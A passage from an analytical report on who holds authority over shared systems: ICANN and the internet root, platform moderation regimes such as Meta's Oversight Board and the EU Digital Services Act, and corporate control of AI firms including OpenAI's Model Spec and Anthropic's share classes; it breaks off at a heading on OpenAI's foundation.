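Control over the root as a whole was much harder to win. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, Brazil, China, Iran and others wanted to move oversight from the American government to an international body. During the talks, the United States announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root. The European Union then surprised the Americans by proposing a new form of oversight by governments, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to her British counterpart to object.

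The summit left ICANN and the American contract in place. It created the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting that makes no decisions, and declared that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance. In August 2005, the Commerce Department had already given its critics an example of what they feared by asking ICANN to delay "xxx", a new name for pornography sites, after thousands of Americans wrote to complain. Other governments also had doubts about the name, but only the American government held the contract.

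The dissatisfied governments next tried the ITU, where they had more votes. Members met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a proposal that would have given governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, then withdrew it. The final text mentioned spam and network security, and a non-binding resolution referred to the ITU's role in internet matters. Late in the conference, an African proposal on states' right of access to telecommunications services passed by 77 votes to 33. The American delegation soon announced that it would not sign the revised treaty.

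Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty, 89 signed and 55 did not, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe. The treaty binds only the countries that accept it, and the others kept the 1988 version. The majority could therefore change the rules for themselves but not for the countries that ran most of the internet's infrastructure. The new treaty also left ICANN's control of internet names unchanged.

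### What replaced the American contract

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency spied on internet traffic. ICANN had no part in the spying, but the news weakened the case for trusting the United States to look after the internet. In October the heads of ICANN and of the main engineering bodies jointly called for the contract's functions to become global. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whom the agency had spied on, agreed with ICANN's head to hold an international conference on the subject.

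The Commerce Department announced in March 2014 that it would give up its role and set conditions for its successor. Most importantly, it would not accept a plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in charge. ICANN's participants spent two years designing a replacement. Senator Ted Cruz campaigned against it, and four state attorneys general went to court at the last moment. As Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reports, a judge in Texas rejected their challenge on the day the contract expired, and American oversight ended on 1 October 2016.

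A subsidiary of ICANN now processes changes to the root, and Verisign publishes them without American approval. Five groups within ICANN took over holding its board to account. They represent the regional bodies that hand out internet addresses, the managers of country names, those with an interest in other top-level names, individual users and governments. Together they can reject a budget, remove a director or dismiss the whole board, and they can enforce these rights in a California court.

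These powers are difficult to use. To dismiss the board, four of the five groups must agree and no more than one may object. Governments have one of the five votes, and they lose it when the dispute is about a board decision to follow their advice. Under the new arrangement, a broad coalition can therefore block the board, but no group can force the board to carry out a decision. By 2025 the groups had never dismissed a board or rejected a budget, which could mean either that the threat works or that it is too hard to carry out.

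American influence did not end with the contract. ICANN is still a Californian non-profit, subject to American courts and to the state's attorney general. In 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the organisation that runs "org" to an investment firm for $1.1 billion. Charities, the biggest users of "org", protested for months. ICANN rejected the sale in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to. The Commerce Department also kept a separate agreement with Verisign that limits the price of "com" names, by far the most popular kind.

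The courts and ICANN have so far shown restraint. Americans who had won damages from Iran over terrorist attacks tried to seize "ir", Iran's country name, but an appeals court turned them down in August 2016. When Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's names from the root in 2022, ICANN refused and said that its role was to keep the internet working.

### Reviews, proposals and new names in 2025 and 2026

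In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed its 20-year review of the Geneva and Tunis summits, made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and left ICANN in charge of internet names. Governments that had wanted oversight in 2005 therefore gained a lasting forum for discussion.

Some of them took the matter back to the ITU. Members sent proposals on the union's role in internet identifiers and the security of the naming system to its Doha conference in November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that, two days before the conference opened, a group of African countries filed an amendment on how the union reviews the treaty that had divided members in Dubai, and that other proposals would have reopened negotiations or ended the review. The Internet Society opposed reopening the treaty and expanding the ITU's role.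 The outcome is not public, but even if the proposals passed, the resulting text, like the Dubai treaty, would not bind a country that refused to accept it.

New top-level names give latecomers another opening, much as a new band of frequencies does. In 2012 ICANN let anyone with $185,000 and the necessary technical means apply for one. It received 1,930 applications, including 911 from North America, 24 from Latin America and 17 from Africa. If applicants for the same name could not settle, the highest bidder won. A company funded by Verisign paid $135 million for "web", which Afilias also wanted.

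The fee for the 2026 round is $227,000, though ICANN offered a limited number of applicants from poorer regions and non-profits a discount of at least 75 percent. It reserved no names for them. CircleID's *ICANN Board to Review New gTLD Round Milestones, Root Server Governance* reports that the board began considering in October how to spend any auction proceeds. That money could help latecomers, as Levin hoped the auction of orbital positions would, but the board will decide who gets it.

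### Twelve operators and 24 votes

Postel's choices from the 1980s and 1990s still determine who runs the root servers. Twelve organisations operate the 13 named servers, with Verisign running two. Nine of the organisations are American, including NASA and two parts of the US military, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Since the early 2000s operators have been able to place copies of a server in many locations, and there are now nearly 2,000 worldwide. A country can therefore host a copy without having any say over the organisation that runs it.

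Root server operators do not choose which names exist. Since 2010 ICANN has also signed the root zone cryptographically, so a resolver that checks the signature can detect a change. But the operators pay their own costs, are accountable to no particular body, and have no procedure for admitting a new operator or removing a bad one. Their advisory committee proposed a system of governance in 2018. After six years of work, a group of operators and other ICANN participants agreed on a detailed plan, which Verd sent to the board in February 2026 (*Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*).

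The plan would create a council to set policy, monitor the service and decide who may be an operator. It would have 24 votes:

| Members | Votes |
|---|---|
| The 12 existing root server operators | 12 |
| Managers of country names | 6 |
| Companies that run other top-level names | 6 |
| Representatives of the engineers' standards body, ICANN's root staff and Verisign as publisher of the root | 0 |

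With half the votes, the operators could block any proposal that needs a majority, including one to remove an operator. They would need only one registry's support to pass their own proposals. Verisign is an operator that also runs "com", so it could influence both groups. Governments, ordinary users and the regional address registries would have no seats.

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the internet's technical design, objected to the plan in a statement to ICANN's board on 15 October 2026. The statement was much stronger than its comments on an earlier draft, in which the IAB (2025) complained mainly that the plan was too vague about accountability. According to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*, the IAB argued that the council could not hold the operators to account, yet would offer them funding and a virtually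 guaranteed future.

The IAB set six conditions for creating the council. Users, governments, engineers and address registries should have seats. Operators, registries and everyone else should each hold a third of the votes, which would cut the operators' share from a half. Nobody should vote in two capacities. An independent panel should hear appeals when the council appoints, suspends or removes an operator. ICANN's participants should have the same checks on the council as they have on the board. The funding should be settled before the council is created. The board discussed the plan that month but had announced no decision when Domain Brief reported the objection.

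ICANN's security committee, SSAC, saw more merit in the plan. It supported the draft as a foundation but asked for more detail, and it pointed to the operators' excellent record of keeping the service running. Huston, a liaison for the engineers in the working group, blames the group's composition for the result. All the operators insisted on taking part individually, which he thinks left the group unable to do more than restate the existing arrangement.

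He suggests relying less on the operators instead of governing them more. Every resolver could download the entire root zone in advance, check its signature and answer queries from its own copy, as Google's public service already does. The copy could come from any source. Leaving the twelve operators would then be easy, although leaving the root zone would still be disastrous.

The operators are not under the heavy pressure to share power that Lipscy's theory would suggest, probably because their service is free and reliable and few people have a reason to look for another. The arrangement seems to survive more because nobody disturbs it than because it gets harder to leave every year. It also makes the council less valuable to a latecomer, which could win a majority there and control the organisations that distribute the list, but still have no say over what is in it.

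### Did the ability to leave decide?

The comparison between the two systems starts from the degree of authority that each group of latecomers reached:

| Latecomers | Highest degree of authority | Acted over the founder's objection? | Changed who got what? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's other members | Rule | Yes on Intelsat's Board, no on rival systems | Yes | No, though the service guarantee did |
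| Users who elected directors in 2000 | Vote | No | No | No |
| Governments as ICANN's advisers | Block | Yes, against companies | Some names, often only for a time | Partly |
| Governments over their country's names | Rule | Yes, against the first managers | Yes | Yes |
| The majority in Dubai, 2012 | Vote | No, the founder stayed out | No | The treaty did, without the founder |
| ICANN's groups since 2016 | Block | No, the founder agreed | Very little | Yes, so far |

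Intelsat broadly fits Lipscy's prediction that members share power where alternatives exist, since Comsat's share fell from 61 percent to 22 percent. The timing fits less well, because the main concession came before most of the alternatives existed. Rival satellites helped the United States, Intelsat's founder, more than the other members because it could leave more profitably than they could. Once it had licensed competitors, a majority on Intelsat's Board meant control of a shrinking company.

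The theory fits the history of internet names until 2014. Rich and populous countries spent more than a decade trying to change who oversaw the root, and they failed because leaving would have done each of them too much harm. Where they could leave with little harm, as with names in Chinese characters, ICANN gave way sooner.

The end of the contract in 2016 is harder to explain with this theory, because the United States gave up its control while nobody had a good alternative. The American role was probably more than a formality, since the United States had fought its European allies to keep it in 2005. The American government probably feared that most governments would agree to move the naming system to the ITU together, which they could have done without creating a second root or cutting anyone off. Lawrence Strickling, the official in charge of the transition, argued that keeping the contract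 would strengthen the countries that wanted such a move.

That threat was remote, because the governments that refused to sign in Dubai would also have refused to follow. But it was easy to guard against, since American officials had promised in 1998 to withdraw and could choose who came next. The theory correctly predicts that the dissatisfied governments would not gain control of the root, but it does not explain why the United States gave up control. American policy and the engineers' opinions matter more in explaining that decision.

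The withdrawal has also held so far. In June 2018 the Commerce Department, under President Trump, asked the public whether it should "unwind" the transition, but it took no further steps. By then, a reversal would have required ICANN and Verisign to agree, or Congress to pass a law forcing them to.

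## Platform moderation: can outsiders govern what private companies run?

ICANN decides which top-level names exist but has almost no say over what people publish under them. On the large platforms, the owners decide what people may publish. They have this power because they run the servers, not because a treaty or licence gave it to them. An outsider therefore cannot file for a share of it, as Tonga filed for satellite positions, or win one by outvoting the founders. The owner has to grant a share, or someone with power over the owner has to force it to.

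### How the companies came to write the rules

Customers did much of the moderating on early online services. America Online (AOL), which sold Americans internet access and ran its own chat rooms, had more than 10,000 volunteers in 1999, according to Salon (1999). They spent at least four hours a week watching chat rooms, hosting discussion boards and helping children with homework. They enforced AOL's rules but did not write them. Two former volunteers sued to be paid as employees. *Aol Case*, a page from the Harvard course Technologies and Politics of Control, lists some of their evidence, including three months of training and timecards for every shift. Priceonomics reports that AOL ended the programme in 2005 and settled in 2010 for $15 million, a third of which went to the volunteers.

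American law at first discouraged companies from moderating, because a company that moderated its forums ran a greater legal risk than one that did nothing. In 1991 a court found that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a libel on its forums, partly because it did not review what people posted there. In 1995 another court held a rival, Prodigy, liable as a publisher because it deleted some posts.

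Congress removed that risk in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under it, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of what its users write, and a service that removes offensive material in good faith keeps its protection. In 1997 an appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that a company was immune even if the victim of a false post had notified it. The judges feared that companies facing a possible lawsuit over every message would delete far too much.

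Unlike the telephone monopolies, platforms received their protection without a duty to serve everyone, so each owner could remove as much or as little content as it liked.

Very few people made those choices. In 2006 YouTube had 60 workers to review every video that users reported. Ten of them, working in shifts around the clock, handled breaches of its terms, guided by a single page of bullet points. Charlotte Willner, who moderated posts at Facebook before 2008, recalled that most of her training came down to "Feel bad? Take it down". Facebook formed a specialist team of about twelve in November 2009, when the site was five years old. Her husband Dave wrote the first full rulebook, which ran to roughly 15,000 words. He replaced words such as "racist" with things a reviewer could observe, because forty reviewers would not agree on what was racist.

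The lawyers who oversaw these rules at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter had trained in the American free speech tradition. Jud Hoffman, who ran policy at Facebook, said his team tried not to copy American law wholesale. Willner admitted that even the company's aim of connecting the world was "not a cultural-neutral mission".

Users had some indirect influence because the companies sold advertising and needed people to stay. Complaints could also change a rule, but only if they reached someone with the power to change it. In 2007 YouTube removed a video of four men beating a prisoner. After journalists and protesters explained that the Egyptian activist Wael Abbas had posted it to expose police abuse, Nicole Wong, the lawyer in charge, restored it and wrote another exception into the rules.

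### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook the company was much harder to reach from Myanmar, where it had no office. In 2013 a SIM card there could cost more than $200. The price fell to about $1.50 after the government let in foreign mobile companies, and by 2018 Facebook had some 18 million users in a country of about 53 million. For many of them, Facebook was effectively the internet.

Local groups and foreign researchers warned Facebook about posts calling for violence against Muslims in Myanmar, especially the Rohingya, a minority whom the state denies citizenship. Aela Callan, an Australian journalist, took the problem to a senior executive in California in November 2013. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay, in which two men died. The president's office asked a consultant to contact the company. He said that he got no answer until the government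 blocked the site, and that Facebook staff then emailed to ask why it was down.

In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told employees at Facebook's headquarters that their site could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Early that year, two of the company's content reviewers spoke Burmese. Facebook translated its rules with help from Madden's centre and gave local groups a private channel for urgent reports.

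In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Two weeks later, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims would attack them on 11 September, while others warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview in April 2018 that the company's systems had detected the messages and stopped them. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they, not Facebook's systems, had found the messages and alerted the company by email. More than four days had passed before their warning reached the right people there, and by then the messages had spread across the country. Zuckerberg apologised for not having made the groups' role clear.

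On 27 August 2018, United Nations investigators called Facebook's response to hate speech slow and ineffective, and said that Myanmar's top generals should face investigation for genocide. The same day, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages, including the commander-in-chief's. Together they had almost 12 million followers. By the end of the year, Facebook had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

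The army did the killing, and nobody has established how much the posts added to it. Local groups could complain to the company for nearly five years, but it acted on a large scale only after the UN and the world's press took up their complaint. Leaving Facebook would not have helped the groups, because the people they wanted to warn were on it.

### The Oversight Board

In November 2018 Zuckerberg announced a plan for an independent body to hear appeals against Facebook's decisions. The company, now called Meta, put $130 million into a trust to pay for this Oversight Board and added $150 million in 2022. The trust employs the members, so Meta cannot dismiss one for an unwelcome ruling. The first 20 included a former prime minister of Denmark and a Yemeni winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. Members choose cases from users' appeals and from questions Meta refers to them.

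An Oversight Board ruling on a particular post binds Meta, which must carry it out within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must reply to them publicly within 60 days. In June 2023, for example, the Board ruled that Meta must remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed it but declined the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

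By the end of 2021, users had sent the Board more than a million appeals, and it had published 20 decisions, overruling Meta in 14 of them. It has continued to overrule Meta in most cases, partly because it picks difficult cases and ones in which Meta has already recognized its mistake. In December 2025 the Board reported that it had made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta had adopted or made progress on about three-quarters of them. That figure combines small and large changes, and finished and unfinished work, but some of the changes matter to users. For example, Meta now tells people which rule it thinks they broke.

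The Oversight Board still uses its binding power. Its 2026 decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* ordered Meta to take down a faked video that contained hate speech against refugees. The Board has less influence over Meta's treatment of other users. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that in June the Board raised serious questions about whether Meta gives people due process before closing their accounts.

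In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for two mistakes made close to elections. Meta had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Board's co-chairs added that Meta had still not published measures of how well it protects elections, which the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 vote.

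Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). It had given the same explanation in 2016, when a live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile, a black motorist, disappeared from Facebook for several hours. The explanation may be true both times, but outsiders cannot check it because the records belong to Meta.

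### Appeals and fines in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to nearly all others since February 2024. It governs how platforms deal with illegal content and with breaches of their own rules, while other European and national laws determine what is illegal.

If Instagram removes a photograph posted by a woman in Lyon, it has to tell her why. She then has six months to complain to Instagram free of charge, and Instagram may not use software alone to decide the complaint. If she loses, she can turn to a private dispute body certified by a national regulator. Instagram pays most of the cost but does not have to accept the outcome. She can also go to court.

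These rights reach far more people than the Oversight Board does. By the Commission's count, users contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in roughly two years, and the platforms reversed about 30 percent. In the first half of 2025, the dispute bodies handled about 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and sided with the user in 52 percent of those they closed. The high reversal rates could mean appeals work well, or the platforms' first decisions are careless.

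The law gives some organisations priority as "trusted flaggers". A national regulator grants the status to groups with expertise in areas such as child abuse or counterfeit goods. Platforms must look at these groups' reports first, but do not have to agree with them. Critics in Germany called the first German flagger, REspect!, a censor, partly because it received public money, but the status only gives its reports priority.

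The European Commission has the power to rule, and it supervises platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services create each year and act to reduce them. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

It used that power for the first time on 5 December 2025, when it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million. The Commission found that X's blue check marks deceived users, since anyone could buy one, and that its archive of advertisements was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to use. It also found that X had failed to give researchers access to public data (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

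The Commission imposed larger fines in 2026, but on shopping sites. It fined Temu, which has Chinese owners, €200 million over illegal products, and in October it accepted the company's plan to deal with them (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). In July it fined AliExpress, also Chinese-owned, €550 million, the largest fine up to that time (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). It is easier to prove that a toy is unsafe than that a design is misleading, and unsafe toys raise no question of free speech. It may also have helped that Washington had no reason to defend the sellers.

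The Commission has moved more slowly on the big social networks. In November 2026 it told TikTok to change its recommendation feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). At the end of that month it made a set of promises by Meta legally binding, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of the current 11 to 20, and anyone appealing against a removal will get a text box and room for three supporting files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

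Meta avoided a fine by agreeing to make changes. The German news site netzpolitik.org calls the improvements superficial and points out that wrongful account bans remain a problem (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). The criticism is fair, but Meta would hardly have shortened the path for Europeans without the threat of a penalty, since the obstacles had saved it work.

Three days after the Meta agreement, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which presents evidence that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of views in the EU. The Commission found that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports on it. Meta can reply before the Commission decides.

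### The American objections

X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2025 decision. This is the first challenge to a DSA penalty to reach that court. On 24 September 2026 the American government applied to join the case on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) argues that the Commission went beyond its territory and ignored the legal separation between a company and its shareholders. The Commission had held Musk personally liable along with X and looked at the turnover of other companies he controls.

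The territorial argument is weak for X itself, which serves millions of Europeans. The argument about shareholders is stronger and could greatly change the size of a fine. Suppose a platform earns €3 billion a year and its owner's other companies earn €27 billion. The largest possible fine is €180 million if only the platform's earnings count and €1.8 billion if all the companies' earnings do. The owner might tolerate a €180 million fine as a cost of business, but probably not one ten times as large.

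American officials also describe the DSA as censorship. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States on those grounds, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law. EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), a statement by European digital-rights groups, presents the X decision as a matter of deception and accountability. The Commission did not order X to delete any posts. The censorship concern is stronger for other parts of the law, because a company that faces large fines over illegal content has a reason to remove lawful posts too, as the American judges in *Zeran* feared.

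The day after the American application, a Commission spokesman said the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens, Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). He added that the Commission had plenty of evidence and would leave the decision to the court. The French Foreign Ministry had already said in *European commission fine against X* (2025) that obeying the DSA is not optional.

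The United States is now the outsider asking a foreign court to restrain a regulator, as other governments did when the FCC capped payments for international calls. The General Court could rule against the Commission on Musk's liability without affecting any user's right of appeal.

### Orders from India and Brazil

The Indian government can order a platform to block posts or accounts, and since 2021 it has required large platforms to employ a compliance officer who lives in India and can face prosecution there. During the farmers' protests of February 2021, the government told Twitter to block hundreds of accounts, including the magazine *The Caravan*'s. Twitter blocked them, restored them within hours and then, after officials threatened its staff with prison, blocked most of them again. It later challenged several such orders in court, but in 2023 the judge rejected the case and fined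 the company 5 million rupees. In February 2026 the government cut the time for obeying an order from 36 hours to three.

India went further with TikTok, banning the app in June 2020 after a deadly clash with Chinese troops on the border. About 200 million Indians lost access. Many moved to Instagram and YouTube, so much of the audience shifted from a Chinese company to American ones.

In Brazil the courts took the lead. In August 2024 the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to block accounts that he accused of attacking democracy. X's owner, Elon Musk, refused and closed the company's Brazilian office. Moraes blocked X across the country and, to collect X's fines, froze the local bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite service run by another Musk company. After more than five weeks X gave in, blocked the accounts, named a legal representative and paid 28.6 million reais, about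 $5 million.

The American government tried to pressure Brazil into changing course. In July 2025 it announced 50 percent tariffs on many Brazilian goods, partly over Brazil's treatment of American platforms, and imposed financial sanctions on Moraes. It lifted the sanctions that December. Brazil's Supreme Court had meanwhile widened platforms' liability for what users post.

India and Brazil both pass the three tests of effective authority over the companies, but this doesn't show that their citizens gained. An elected government may represent users better than a firm in California, but the accounts India blocked belonged largely to critics of its government. Brazil's orders came from a court, which kept many of them secret.

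### TikTok changes hands

The United States took the same approach when it was the outsider. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, controlled what some 170 million Americans saw on the app. Lawmakers feared that China's government could use TikTok to collect data or shape opinion, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell the American business or lose access to the country. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. TikTok went dark for about half a day, and President Trump then postponed enforcement for a year while his officials arranged a deal.

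In a deal that closed on 22 January 2026, the American software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15 percent of a new company that runs TikTok in the United States. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The new company decides on American content rules and retrains the recommendation system on American data, but it licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, which also kept the advertising and shopping business. China's government had to approve the export of the algorithm, so it could block a full sale.

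No foreign government has forced the sale of an American platform in this way. The United States could do it because ByteDance stood to lose more by leaving the American market than by selling. The law did nothing for users, who have no seat on the new board. Within days, some users accused the new owners of suppressing videos critical of immigration raids, and the company blamed a power failure at a data centre.

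### The moderators' lawsuits in Kenya

Most people who enforce platform rules work for contractors, often far from the platforms' headquarters. In 2019 Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa to Nairobi to review Facebook posts for Sama, an outsourcing firm, for about $2 an hour. He watched killings and abuse all day. Sama dismissed him after he tried to organise a strike, and in May 2022 he sued both Sama and Meta.

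Meta answered that it was not his employer and had no business in Kenya. In February 2023 a Nairobi court ruled that he could sue it there anyway. By then Sama was ending its moderation work and dismissing about 260 people. Some 185 of them brought a second case, claiming that the new contractor had blacklisted them. The judge temporarily stopped the dismissals and found that Meta was the real employer. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could go to trial. By the end of that year, more than 140 of the moderators had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

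American moderators with similar injuries won $52 million from Facebook in a 2020 settlement. The Kenyans have won the right to be heard by a court, and in 2023 more than 150 workers voted in Nairobi to form a union. But the Kenyan jobs had gone, and Meta's contractors moved work to Ghana, where moderators soon made similar complaints. In December 2024 President William Ruto, who wanted to attract outsourcing firms, promised to change the law to protect them from such cases. The moderators asked for better pay and care, not for a say in the rules they applied, so even a complete victory would leave those rules to Meta.

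### What Meta withdrew in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Since December 2016 outside organisations had rated posts, and Meta had attached warnings to the posts rated false and shown them to fewer people. Meta paid the organisations, and they could not remove anything. Meta replaced the programme with community notes, a system borrowed from X. Users write a comment under a misleading post, and the comment appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

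At the same time, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, and users may now, for instance, call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Zuckerberg argued that the old system had made too many mistakes and that the fact-checkers had been politically biased. American conservatives had complained of this for years without getting their way. Their candidate had won the presidency two months before the change, so from their side it looks like a victory for outsiders who had gained strength elsewhere, which fits Krasner's argument well.

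The Oversight Board could not stop Meta from changing its policy, but it kept its power over individual posts. In April 2025 it complained that Meta had acted hastily and had published no assessment of the effects on human rights. It also ordered the company to remove three posts about the previous summer's riots in Britain.

American users had no law to appeal to. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing political views. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to lower courts, and most of the justices wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to put in its feed. The constitution therefore makes it hard for American governments to write moderation rules, whichever party controls them.

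Meta kept fact-checkers in Europe. The DSA does not require them, but it requires large platforms to assess the risks of a major change before making it, and a platform that does this poorly might be fined. Meta has had more freedom elsewhere, and by October 2026 it was testing community notes in 16 Latin American countries.

### Who could take the gains back

| Outsiders | Highest degree of authority | Acted over the owner's objection? | Changed who got what? | Who could take it back |
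|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar's local groups | Voice | No | Little before August 2018 | The company |
| American fact-checkers | Voice | No | Yes, how many people saw a post | Meta, which did in 2025 |
| Oversight Board | Rule over single posts, voice on policy | Yes | Yes, for those posts | Meta, by not renewing the money |
| European users | Voice, with a right to an answer | Sometimes, through regulators and courts | Yes, millions of restored posts and accounts | EU lawmakers |
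| European Commission | Rule | Yes | Partly | EU lawmakers and courts |
| Indian government, Brazil's Supreme Court | Rule | Yes | Yes | Later governments and judges |
| US government, over TikTok | Rule | Yes, though ByteDance kept a share | Yes | Congress |
| Kenyan moderators | Voice | Yes, through the courts | Little so far | Kenya's parliament, or the company by moving the work |

A platform's owner can take back any power it gave outsiders voluntarily, as Meta did with its fact-checkers when American politics changed. The Oversight Board is better protected, because its trust already holds its funding and its charter cannot change without the trustees' agreement. But the trust will eventually need more money, and Meta can ignore any of the board's recommendations.

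To escape a law, a platform's owner has to leave the country or persuade its government to reconsider. X tried leaving Brazil but came back within weeks, because it lost millions of users while Brazilians could switch to other services. Persuasion may work better. The EU could soften the Digital Services Act in exchange for lower American tariffs. Users who rely on the law to get their posts restored would have no vote in those talks, although they do elect the European Parliament, which would have to approve any change to the law.

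## Who holds power over AI in late 2026 and who is left out

The companies that build the strongest AI models decide how those models behave, much as platform owners decide what people may post. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman adds in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that a few private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States still have power over markets, infrastructure, essential supplies and the firms themselves. International rules are mostly non-binding.

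Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, points out that American public agencies set the early internet's research agenda and protocols, and companies later worked within that framework. Private firms, by contrast, built the foundations of today's AI, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024. The US government therefore never had a contract over AI like the one it held over the internet's root zone.

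### The rules companies write for their models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the revision of 29 October. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build products on the models can direct them within those boundaries, and users can direct them within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. For example, a bank could restrict its chatbot to questions about accounts, and a customer could ask it for shorter answers, but neither could remove OpenAI's safety boundaries.

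OpenAI's revised Model Spec organises its guidance around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The values it chooses may matter more as its models take on more work without detailed instructions. The company also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so even OpenAI does not fully control them.

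AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take. A company can usually rewrite its own framework. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will accept embedded evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will do more to slow development only if the whole industry does.

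### Anthropic's founding share

Anthropic wrote its founders' control into its charter when it sold shares to the public. In Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, it described five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
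| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else |
| A | The public, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No vote, unless the law requires one |

Only Class A and Class N shares carry a financial stake in the company. The offering closed on 20 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced that day that the offering had covered 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Anthropic had warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

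If every other shareholder supported a proposal and the founders' company opposed it, the proposal would fail by 50.1 to 49.9. Selling another billion Class A shares would not change that result. The founders' majority cannot shrink as the company grows, unlike the American share of the votes in Intelsat.

Anthropic's founders can also keep control while owning little of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent. They would then own about 2 percent in total and still cast 50.1 percent of the votes.

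While all seven founders remain, any four can together decide how to use the share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as those of Class A holders, so the public could decide the matter. The share lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

The trust's share has no expiry date. The trust has five seats for trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and four were filled in October. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and another runs a national security think tank. On paper, the trust has the power to rule the company because it chooses most of the directors. But the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They act through directors,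 who depend on executives for much of what they know. Aghion and Tirole described this kind of gap between formal and real authority.

Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders would need their employees' support, and employees would have more influence over whether to overrule the trust than investors who paid billions. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left.

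The cost of computing is another obstacle for new competitors. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, a sum few governments could match, and expects to need more.

### OpenAI's foundation

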